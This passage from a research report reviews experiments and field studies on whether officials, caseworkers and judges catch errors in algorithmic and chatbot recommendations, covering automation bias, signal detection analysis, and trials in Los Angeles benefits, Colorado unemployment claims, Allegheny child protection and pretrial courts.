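The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, but they define the term narrowly, as deferring to software more than to a human adviser.

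To test selective adherence, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, and analysed only participants of Dutch descent. In March 2020, 12.3 per cent of citizens followed the score when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch name. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the result is significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. On the usual two-sided test p is 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9 against 6.2 per cent). Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent.

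The pattern was reversed among the civil servants, of whom 5.0 per cent followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent against the one with the Dutch name. They answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm and wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that awareness of the scandal explains the result, which is plausible. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms trusted the algorithm's score about as much as the consultants'. Officials may behave differently once a scandal has faded.

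These results do not show that an agency's officials catch errors. If officials accept 80 of 100 wrong outputs from software and 80 of 100 wrong recommendations from a colleague, they defer equally to both, but they catch only 20 per cent of the errors. The Dutch participants mostly overrode the score, but nobody can say whether they were right to, because the teachers were invented and had no real performance to predict. If the score was as accurate as participants were told, many of them may have overridden correct outputs. They also saw the contradictory evidence in the same small table as the score, whereas an official has to find the doctor's letter in the file.

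The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To test for this impact, researchers need outputs they know to be right or wrong.

### Wrong answers put before caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to such a test. It took place in Los Angeles between May and July 2025, with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-benefit rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions on errors found in audits of real cases, and two specialist auditors confirmed the correct answer to each.

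A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot suggestion for each question. The researchers had prepared right and wrong suggestions and mixed them so that the chatbot's accuracy varied by caseworker from 53 to 100 per cent.

Caseworkers who saw the suggestions answered 70 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 49 per cent in the control group. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which covers the same trial and a later pilot, reports an average improvement of 40 per cent.

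Wrong suggestions, however, made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the control group was right 38 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 72.9 per cent with a right suggestion and fell to 18.5 per cent with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group answered correctly. They cut accuracy on those questions by about two thirds, so many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right on their own, though only four of the 35 questions were easy.

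Caseworkers answered correctly after 18.5 per cent of wrong suggestions (the catch rate) and wrongly after 27.1 per cent of correct ones (the false override rate). At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than 59 per cent of the time. The 35 questions were harder than average, but on the whole test, caseworkers whose chatbot was 80 to 93 per cent accurate still scored only 73 per cent, and those whose chatbot was 96 to 100 per cent accurate scored 76 per cent. Both groups would have done better by copying every suggestion.

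Participants seem to have had little idea how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates barely correlated with its true accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

Officials who decide claims might do better, because they have more training in fewer programmes. Only 4 per cent of these caseworkers called themselves very familiar with the material. More than a third failed a demanding attention check, though excluding those who failed did not change the direction of the results. But the question topics came from mistakes that agency staff had made in real cases, so officials can make these mistakes too.

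### Sensitivity and suspicion

The caseworkers rejected many suggestions but did not reliably pick out the wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this kind of problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people distinguish a signal, in a reviewer's case a wrong output, from noise.

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before rejecting an output. A single accuracy figure combines the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a reviewer's accuracy can change because they see the difference better or because they have become more suspicious, and that these call for opposite remedies.

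Sensitivity, written *d′*, can be calculated from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. Reviewer A, from the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, caught 40 per cent of wrong outputs and spoilt 2 per cent of correct ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.80. Suppose the agency wants a catch rate of 70 per cent. It could tell Reviewer A to be more suspicious, which lowers the criterion but leaves sensitivity where it was. Or it could make errors easier to see, for instance by showing the original payslip beside the figure that the software read from it.

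| | Reviewer A | More suspicious | Better able to see errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.58 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| False override rate | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 200 | 350 | 350 |
| Correct outputs spoilt | 190 | about 960 | 190 |
| Errors left | 490 | about 1,110 | 340 |

Without any review there would be 500 errors, so the suspicious reviewer more than doubles them.

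The Los Angeles caseworkers seem to have differed in criterion and to have had very little sensitivity. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mainly on a caseworker's general tendency to agree, not on whether the suggestion was right. Trust had a similar effect in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on people who used a chatbot to look up information. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if trust changes only the criterion.

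People can even do worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer without reasons or sources agreed with 78 per cent of its wrong answers and 67 per cent of its right ones. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, and they warn against generalising from the result. The same caution applies to the 18.5 per cent from Los Angeles. A catch rate depends on which errors the researchers choose, so it shouldn't be applied to an office whose software makes different ones.

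Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs also depends on what they can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, or information that suggests a problem. If no cue is available, neither training nor effort will raise reviewers' sensitivity to errors.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Even a perfectly rational reviewer faces a difficulty when software is usually right. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a theoretical paper, shows how to calculate the best threshold for deciding that a signal is present, based on how often signals occur, how well the reviewer can tell them from noise, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

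If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, a reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. The evidence has to be at least 19 times as likely when 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and 99 times when 1 per cent are wrong.

If the curves are normal, as the theory usually assumes, a reviewer with Reviewer A's sensitivity who leaves the fewest errors overall would catch about 23 per cent of wrong outputs in the first case and only 5 per cent in the second. In the second case, 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors. Without being lazy or biased, this reviewer misses 95 of them, corrects five, and makes about three correct outputs wrong.

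The best catch rate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, it rises from 23 to about 45 per cent if missing a wrong output does three times as much harm as overriding a correct one. An agency that wants officials to stop wrongful denials could therefore tell them how much worse it considers those than overpayments, but it would have to accept more mistaken overrides.

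There is less evidence on how people respond to rare errors. In Los Angeles, caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot did not agree with it significantly more often than those with a poor one. This suggests they did not adjust their criterion as the theory recommends, but they answered only 45 questions and could hardly have worked out the error rate. Those with the best chatbots also saw at most two wrong suggestions each, too few to show how well people catch one error in a hundred. Skitka's flight simulation did not vary how often the aid was wrong, so it does not provide this evidence either.

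### Discrimination in plain view, and what explanations do

A reviewer may also have to notice that software is unfair. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

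The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict these results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less so. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, either alone or with one of the two versions, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well.

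The researchers told participants that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had added to or taken from an applicant's grade, so participants could see when an applicant had gained points for being a man. They still followed the generic version as often as the fair one.

Participants did not follow either very closely. Even when the software rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. Participants overrode the software readily, but they were no more likely to do so when its advice was discriminatory.

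The software still changed who was chosen. Without it, participants favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version turned it into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes the same way, even if no single decision looks odd. For example, if decision-makers would otherwise choose 500 men and 500 women from 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and the software shifts 50 of those choices from the woman to the man, they end up choosing 550 men and 450 women.

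EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination, but the experiment supports only the milder claim that oversight did not prevent it. Participants often ignored the generic version, so they probably discriminated less than it would have alone, but they also missed some of its good advice. It is unclear whether they would have called its recommendations wrong, because their pay depended on results and the generic version matched the recorded results in about 92 per cent of cases, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair version. Participants interviewed later put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations.

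Showing participants the reasons for each recommendation did not make them more selective here. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), by contrast, seeing a language model's arguments seems to have helped participants answer more accurately when the model's guess was wrong, compared with participants who did not see them. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a benefit system around it.

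The results may be mixed partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have an incentive to look closely. If a draft refusal quotes the section on voluntary resignation, an official can compare that section with the claimant's letter, but a fluent paragraph about why the claimant does not qualify may only make the refusal more convincing.

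For this reason, Gosciak and colleagues recommend adding word-for-word quotations from policy documents, but they are still testing whether these improve accuracy. They are more doubtful about general warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes, which have had little success elsewhere and may also reduce trust in correct suggestions.

### Deciding before seeing the output

If wrong outputs draw people away from answers they would have given on their own, an obvious remedy is to have officials record a decision before they see the software's. None of the Dutch experiments, the Los Angeles trial or the Joint Research Centre's experiment tested this, but the Los Angeles control group allows a rough estimate of the effect. Caseworkers in that group, who worked unaided, answered the 35 questions correctly 38 per cent of the time. If everyone had decided first and never changed their answers, accuracy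 on questions with a wrong suggestion would have risen from 18.5 to 38 per cent, but accuracy on questions with a right suggestion would have fallen from 73 to 38 per cent.

So deciding first would help only if a disagreement made the official go back to the file. It might also protect prejudices along with sound judgement. The Joint Research Centre asked participants what kind of applicant they preferred and showed them their answers before they saw any recommendations. Those preferences still influenced their choices about equally, whichever version of the software they had, or if they had none.

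An alternative is to show officials the evidence without telling them what to decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares software that recommends an answer with software that helps the user examine a hypothesis. It warns that users can perform equally well with both but set different thresholds for accepting evidence. An agency that tried this approach would therefore need to count missed errors and mistaken overrides separately.

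### The Colorado trial

None of these participants was a government official working on real claims. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, came much closer to those conditions by testing a language model inside Colorado's unemployment agency. They used past claims that began with a resignation, as the warehouse worker's did. When the reason for leaving is unclear or disputed between worker and employer, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted questions, which adjudicators could edit, delete or add to. It ran on a small open model adapted to the task, because claimants' data could not leave the agency's secure system.

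The researchers gave each of 200 claims to four of eight adjudicators, two working with the tool and two without. The adjudicators switched between the two conditions each week and produced 788 drafts in total. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and said which they preferred, without knowing how each had been written. Some pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent or a draft by the model alone.

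All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But the quality reviewers did not significantly prefer the drafts written with it (p = 0.37), and the average saving of four seconds per claim could easily be chance. Adjudicators who had the tool asked slightly more questions, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8.

The tool looked much better when compared with the agency's past practice. The quality reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54 per cent of comparisons and the original questions in 31 per cent. Magesh and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but it rests on only 90 comparisons and is not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original ones, by 56 per cent to 26 per cent in 105 comparisons, a statistically significant difference. If the agency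 had compared the tool only with its old files, it could have credited the software with an improvement that its staff achieved unaided.

Magesh and colleagues also report little sign that adjudicators relied on the tool too much or too little. The adjudicators sent 22 per cent of its drafts unchanged and discarded only 1 per cent. The quality reviewers preferred edited drafts to unedited ones, so the adjudicators' edits improved the drafts.

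The trial is good evidence that officials can improve a draft, but it doesn't show how often they catch errors, because it tested help with fact-finding and included no deliberately faulty drafts. A test of error detection could, for example, give adjudicators a list of questions for the warehouse worker that covered her notice period and last day but left out why she resigned. An adjudicator might add the missing question, or might correct only the wording and send the list. Four of the eight adjudicators said the model at least sometimes suggested topics they might otherwise have missed. This is a point in the model's favor, but such adjudicators might also fail to notice when it left a topic out.

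### Workload and habit

Without the tool, the adjudicators still wrote better drafts than the agency's old ones. Magesh and colleagues suggest that this could be because they had no backlog to clear during the trial and the researchers' screen put the relevant information in one place. It could also be that the managers who chose the participants picked unusually skilled people, or that the adjudicators took more care because they knew they were being studied. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary the workload.

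The Los Angeles trial did not either, although its participants worked quickly. They took a median of 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without, so they did not spend extra time checking the chatbot. As the test went on, all of them got faster, and accuracy fell slightly in the control group but rose slightly among caseworkers with suggestions. There is therefore no sign that tiredness made those caseworkers more vulnerable overall.

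Habit may matter more than fatigue from a single session. In Spatola's own research, getting direct answers from the system was associated with greater reliance on it over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures for this either, but the finding is worrying for offices where officials may see hundreds of good drafts before a bad one.

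### Conditions that experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments had limited practice with the software, so the results cannot show whether an official who uses the same software for years is more likely to learn its typical mistakes or to stop looking for them. A caseworker in Los Angeles who answered 45 questions at the median speed needed about half an hour. The Dutch participants made a single decision about three teachers, and even the Colorado adjudicators worked on only about ten trial claims a week.

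The error rates were also artificial. Some of the Los Angeles caseworkers saw wrong suggestions on nearly half their questions, a rate no agency should tolerate in a working system. The researchers wanted to know how people respond to different error rates, and they needed enough wrong suggestions to measure those responses. If software is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer has to check 2,000 cases, on average, to encounter 20 errors.

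Participants also faced few consequences for their decisions. The Joint Research Centre's professionals earned a few euros, and no real teacher lost her job because of the Dutch experiments. Officials might be more careful than participants because their mistakes can do serious harm. But they might also override outputs less often, because doing so can take time and trouble that participants were spared. The experiments could therefore make reviewers look either better or worse than they would be at work.

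Some effects appear only when a tool becomes part of the job. After the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers used a chatbot in their daily work during a 14-week pilot. According to Digital Government Hub, they tended to use it less over time, and successful adoption needed continuing support from their organisations.

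## Studies of working systems in child protection and the courts

The strongest evidence that officials can resist wrong outputs in their daily work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to screen a report in, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. Since August 2016 the worker has also seen a risk score, which was often wrong for the first 17 months because of the fault.

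### The Allegheny score fault

The software, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, draws on county records about everyone named in a report, including earlier contact with child welfare, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. One model estimates the probability that the county will place the child outside the home, and another the probability that someone will report the child again. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, it adds a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The worker can still screen the report out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

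The fault was in the database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some facts the models needed, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared the score that workers saw with the score the models should have produced. They studied 10,946 referrals made between August 2016 and December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

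| Score shown to the worker | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

The fault also hid flags. Of 2,849 referrals that should have had one, 1,958 did not show it.

Fogliato and colleagues first checked whether the tool had changed workers' decisions, since a worker who ignored every score would also ignore the wrong ones. They found that it had. Among referrals whose correct score called for a flag, the share screened in rose from 65 per cent before the tool to 77 per cent afterwards, while among the rest it fell from 61 to 49 per cent.

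When the displayed score was too low, the odds that workers screened in the referral for investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for referrals that had the same correct score and showed it. Simply following the displayed score would have led to fewer investigations of these families. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the odds that the county then offered the family services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. Workers screened in referrals that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not they saw one.

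The result about services is more convincing because, according to Allegheny County (2024), neither the assigned investigator nor any caseworker ever sees the score.

Workers did less well with flags that appeared by mistake. They seem to have screened in the wrongly flagged referrals more often than similar ones without a flag (odds about 2.4 times as high, p = 0.02), and the families were less likely to need services. There were only 41 such referrals, and the result does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Fogliato and colleagues had chosen. Still, it may be a sign of automation bias in the one situation where disagreeing with the software meant persuading a supervisor.

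In an earlier version of the study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were more positive about the flags. They found that workers screened in 66 per cent of all flagged cases but only 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged ones. Both findings could be true, because workers may have rejected wrong flags more readily than right ones and still investigated some families they would have left alone without a flag.

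### What the fault cannot show

The fault mostly affected families with a record of some kind, because a wrongly returned zero can hide only a history that exists. Fogliato and colleagues could predict the size of the error from other facts about the case much better than chance. Two referrals with the same correct score could therefore differ in ways that a worker would hear on the phone. Workers may have investigated families with low displayed scores because the calls were alarming, without ever suspecting that the scores were wrong.

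Most of the errors were also small. Only about a tenth of scores were off by more than five points, and many referrals missing the flag they should have had still showed a fairly high score. A worker who saw a 16 instead of an 18 could make the right decision without noticing the error.

The "correct" score is only a prediction. The study shows that workers were not badly misled when the software miscalculated, but it provides little evidence of what they do when a properly calculated score is wrong about a particular family. It does not measure how often they catch such errors, because nobody knows which of the 10,946 families needed an investigation.

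The workers also had unusually good evidence. They had the caller's account, which the models did not use, and they could open the county records that the faulty queries had retrieved incorrectly. If they had seen only the software's inputs, an erroneous zero would have looked like a clean history.

### Smaller racial gaps and the question of accuracy

According to several studies, the workers who use the Allegheny tool make its results fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have screened in 68 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children. Workers who saw its scores screened in 50 per cent of Black children and 43 per cent of white children, which reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to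 7.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on the tool as showing that workers reduced its racial bias by overriding "erroneous decisions". The percentages do not establish that the decisions were erroneous. Suppose the algorithm selects 680 of 1,000 Black children and 500 of 1,000 white children, and half of the selected children in each group need an investigation. If workers removed 180 of the Black children and 70 of the white children at random, they would produce the same smaller gap that Cheng and colleagues found, but they would also screen out about 125 children who needed an investigation. To show that the workers were more accurate, a study would have to find out what happened to the children they screened out.

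Part of the reduction comes from investigating fewer families overall. Fogliato and colleagues removed this effect by calculating which referrals the algorithm would have chosen if it had screened in as many as the workers did. It would have screened in 66 per cent of referrals involving Black children and 51 per cent of the others, while the workers screened in 62 and 53 per cent. The workers' gap was still smaller, at 9 percentage points compared with 15, but it had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced. On this evidence, the tool neither increased nor reduced the disparity in the workers' decisions.

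*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is more favourable and finds that the tool reduced the racial gaps in screening and in removals from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, which is a reason to want independent replication but not to dismiss the result. The two studies also compared different groups. Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals involving a Black child with all other referrals, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared Black children with white children.

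### Colorado caseworkers who explained the scores away

Figures on decisions alone cannot fully show whether the Allegheny workers were weighing the scores or often disregarding them. Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, make it easier to tell these two behaviors apart. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in which small teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years.

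These teams reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached a provisional decision before opening the score, a sequence that the experiments discussed earlier did not test. Across all the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a report about a child with lacerations lacked important details, and the team was ready to screen it out. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that they could not rule out abuse. In the other, the team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and alerted the colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the child.

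Otherwise the caseworkers accepted scores that matched the team's view without question and found reasons to discount those that did not. They said that a contradictory score gave too much weight to old history or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. They paid little attention to scores near the middle of the scale, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

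Some of this criticism was accurate. The tool did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect a child's new injury or the parents' recent separation. Other explanations the caseworkers gave were guesses. For instance, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

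Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions (p = 0.72). The sample is small, comes from one county and includes reports for which the team had no access to the score. The result also doesn't show that the caseworkers were wrong to keep to their decisions. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on a report, much of it on evidence that the software had never received. But when a score conflicted with their decision, the teams mostly looked for a fault in the software, which counts against the hope that officials who decide first will go back to the file after such a conflict.

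The recordings came from a larger randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report in *Algorithms and Decision-making*. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the score had modest effects. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases, perhaps because they feared missing a child in danger, but were no more willing to leave low-risk families alone.

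Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, the case system could show the score to teams meeting in the morning but not to those meeting in the afternoon, which created something like an experiment. The dataset had about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a report. Access to the score led teams to screen in fewer lower-risk reports and to direct some other families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. It had no clear effect on high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more.

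This is weaker evidence than the number of records suggests. The main regressions use only 6,845 of them. For the period before the tool was introduced, the researchers could not reliably tell from the county's data which meetings took place in the morning, so they could not properly check whether morning and afternoon teams had always differed. In the analysis with the most controls, using the score was associated with a screen-in rate about nine percentage points lower for reports in the low and medium categories and about two points lower for those rated very low. The difference between these two estimates is only marginally significant.

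The display itself may have had a small effect on which reports were investigated. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above the thresholds where the software changed its risk label and colour. Crossing most thresholds made no difference, but reports just inside the red "very high" category were more likely to be investigated than nearly identical reports just below it, in orange.

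### Trials that followed what happened to children

None of these studies can show whether children were safer. The most encouraging evidence that children can be safer with the help of an algorithm comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Child protection workers decided in real time which reports to investigate, with or without an algorithm's help. Access to the algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 29 per cent.

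Hospitals admit injured children whether or not the child protection agency has investigated, so the main result does not depend on the agency's view of its own decisions. This is a considerable advantage over counting removals or accepted cases. But a sample of this size includes few serious injuries, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

The workers achieved this by focusing more on other information that the algorithm drew their attention to, not by following the score. At every score level, they directed investigations to children at greater risk of harm. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the algorithm also did better than the algorithm would have done by itself. This estimate is less certain than the trial's main result because the algorithm did not decide any family's case alone. *Better Together?* also finds that, among children with low scores, access to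 the algorithm reduced the disproportionate investigation of Black children.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. The trial tested the effect of giving a risk score, alongside the usual records, to supervisors who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, little changed for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Fewer later reports may mean less maltreatment, but they may also reflect children in foster care no longer living in the homes that earlier reports were about, so I would give more weight to the hospital admissions in Grimon and Mills' trial.

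Both trials show that officials with a score can do better than officials without one. For ethical reasons, neither trial displayed scores that the researchers knew to be wrong, so the trials do not measure how many wrong scores the officials caught.

### Judges and risk scores

Risk scores for criminal defendants have a longer and more disappointing record. Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant, set conditions such as a cash payment, or keep the defendant in jail. The scores estimate the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Simulations had suggested that following such predictions would greatly reduce the jail population. Fogliato and colleagues report that studies of working systems rarely found large and lasting reductions, mostly because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores.

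Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed early data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. This resembles the result in Douglas County, though a lone judge at a short hearing has less chance to discuss the score than a team of caseworkers does.

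Kentucky encouraged judges to release defendants with low or moderate scores, and Albright (2019) found that the racial gap grew after the scores came into use. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The Allegheny workers had, if anything, reduced the tool's disparity, so discretion can either widen or narrow racial gaps.

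Stevenson and Doleac (2019) give a reason not to treat every override as a mistake. They studied risk scores used in Virginia to sentence people after conviction, rather than to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Youth was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, which raises their scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a high-scoring 19-year-old a short sentence may therefore agree entirely with the prediction.

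*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most direct test of overrides. For 90 per cent of the judges studied, overriding the algorithm's recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, and most of these judges did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. An average for the whole court would hide this difference, and a rule that gave every judge the same freedom to override would not account for it.

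Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines in Maryland, where people calculated the recommended sentences by hand and sometimes got them wrong. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low. Although people rather than software made the errors, this is one of the few studies outside a laboratory that examines errors in each direction separately.

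### The outcomes nobody observes

The court studies need elaborate methods because researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases that person. They can therefore check an override that releases someone the software recommended detaining, but not one that detains someone the software recommended releasing.

Suppose software recommends release for 800 defendants, but a judge detains 200 of them. Of the 600 released, 60 (10 per cent) miss their court date. If 20 of the 200 detainees would have missed theirs if released, the judge chose no better than chance. If 100 would have, the judge recognised an important risk that the software's recommendations did not reflect. The court's records would look the same in both cases. Across all 800 defendants, anywhere from 60 to 260 would have missed court if released.

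Filling the gap by assuming that detainees would have behaved like released defendants with the same score also assumes that the judge knew nothing relevant beyond the score. A study of overrides is supposed to find out whether that is true.

A better method uses differences between judges. Suppose that a second judge in the same court receives another 800 defendants by rota, so that the two groups are alike on average. She detains only 50 and releases 750, of whom 90 miss their court date. Her 150 additional releases account for 30 additional missed dates, a rate of 20 per cent. The first judge's additional detainees were therefore about twice as risky as the people he released, so his choices were better than random selection, although four in five of these detainees would have returned to court. Angelova and colleagues build on comparisons of this general kind. The method works only if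 the stricter judge detains roughly the same people as the more lenient one, plus some others. If one judge is more concerned about drug offences and the other about missed appointments, the additional releases no longer correspond to a specific group of people.

In child protection, too, the measure of whether the screeners or the software were right depends partly on the screeners' decision. Fogliato and colleagues could see whether a family needed services only if the county had investigated. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the software's score predicted removals from home better than the screening teams' decisions did, but an agency is unlikely to remove a child from a family it never visited. A correct decision to investigate can also look like a false alarm if the family gets help and the child comes to no harm.

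Random assignment avoids part of this difficulty. A trial can compare injuries among all the children whose workers had a score with injuries among all those whose workers did not, without judging which individual decisions were right. Grimon and Mills showed a benefit this way. Their result can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because it is impossible to tell from a lower injury total which wrong scores the workers noticed.

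### What separated the better results from the others

Where reviewers did well, they usually had relevant information that the software lacked. The Allegheny workers had the telephone call and the original records, and the workers in Grimon and Mills' trial paid more attention to information outside the score. The successful judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were more likely to use relevant facts that the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Having more information is evidently not enough, since the other nine in ten judges also saw the defendant and the charge sheet.

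The Douglas County teams also had the report, the history and time to talk. They would probably have resisted a miscalculated score, but they resisted nearly all the other scores too. In the terms used for the laboratory experiments, this looks more like a strict criterion for accepting the software's advice than an ability to tell good advice from bad. Allegheny provides better evidence of that ability because workers there moved towards the scores in general but did not follow miscalculated ones.

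How easily an official can disagree also seems to matter. The only sign of automation bias in Allegheny concerned flags that staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a similar rule for agencies whose staff neglect the score. Teams would presume that high-risk reports need investigation and give reasons for any exception. This might lead staff to use an accurate tool more, but judging by the thin evidence from Allegheny, it could also cause more needless investigations when the score is wrong.

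The software and the official must also be trying to answer roughly the same question. Virginia's score predicted reoffending, but its judges also had to decide how much blame a young offender deserved. The gap is narrower in child protection, but predicting whether a child will be removed from home within two years still differs from deciding whether the reported facts legally amount to a serious risk to the child now.

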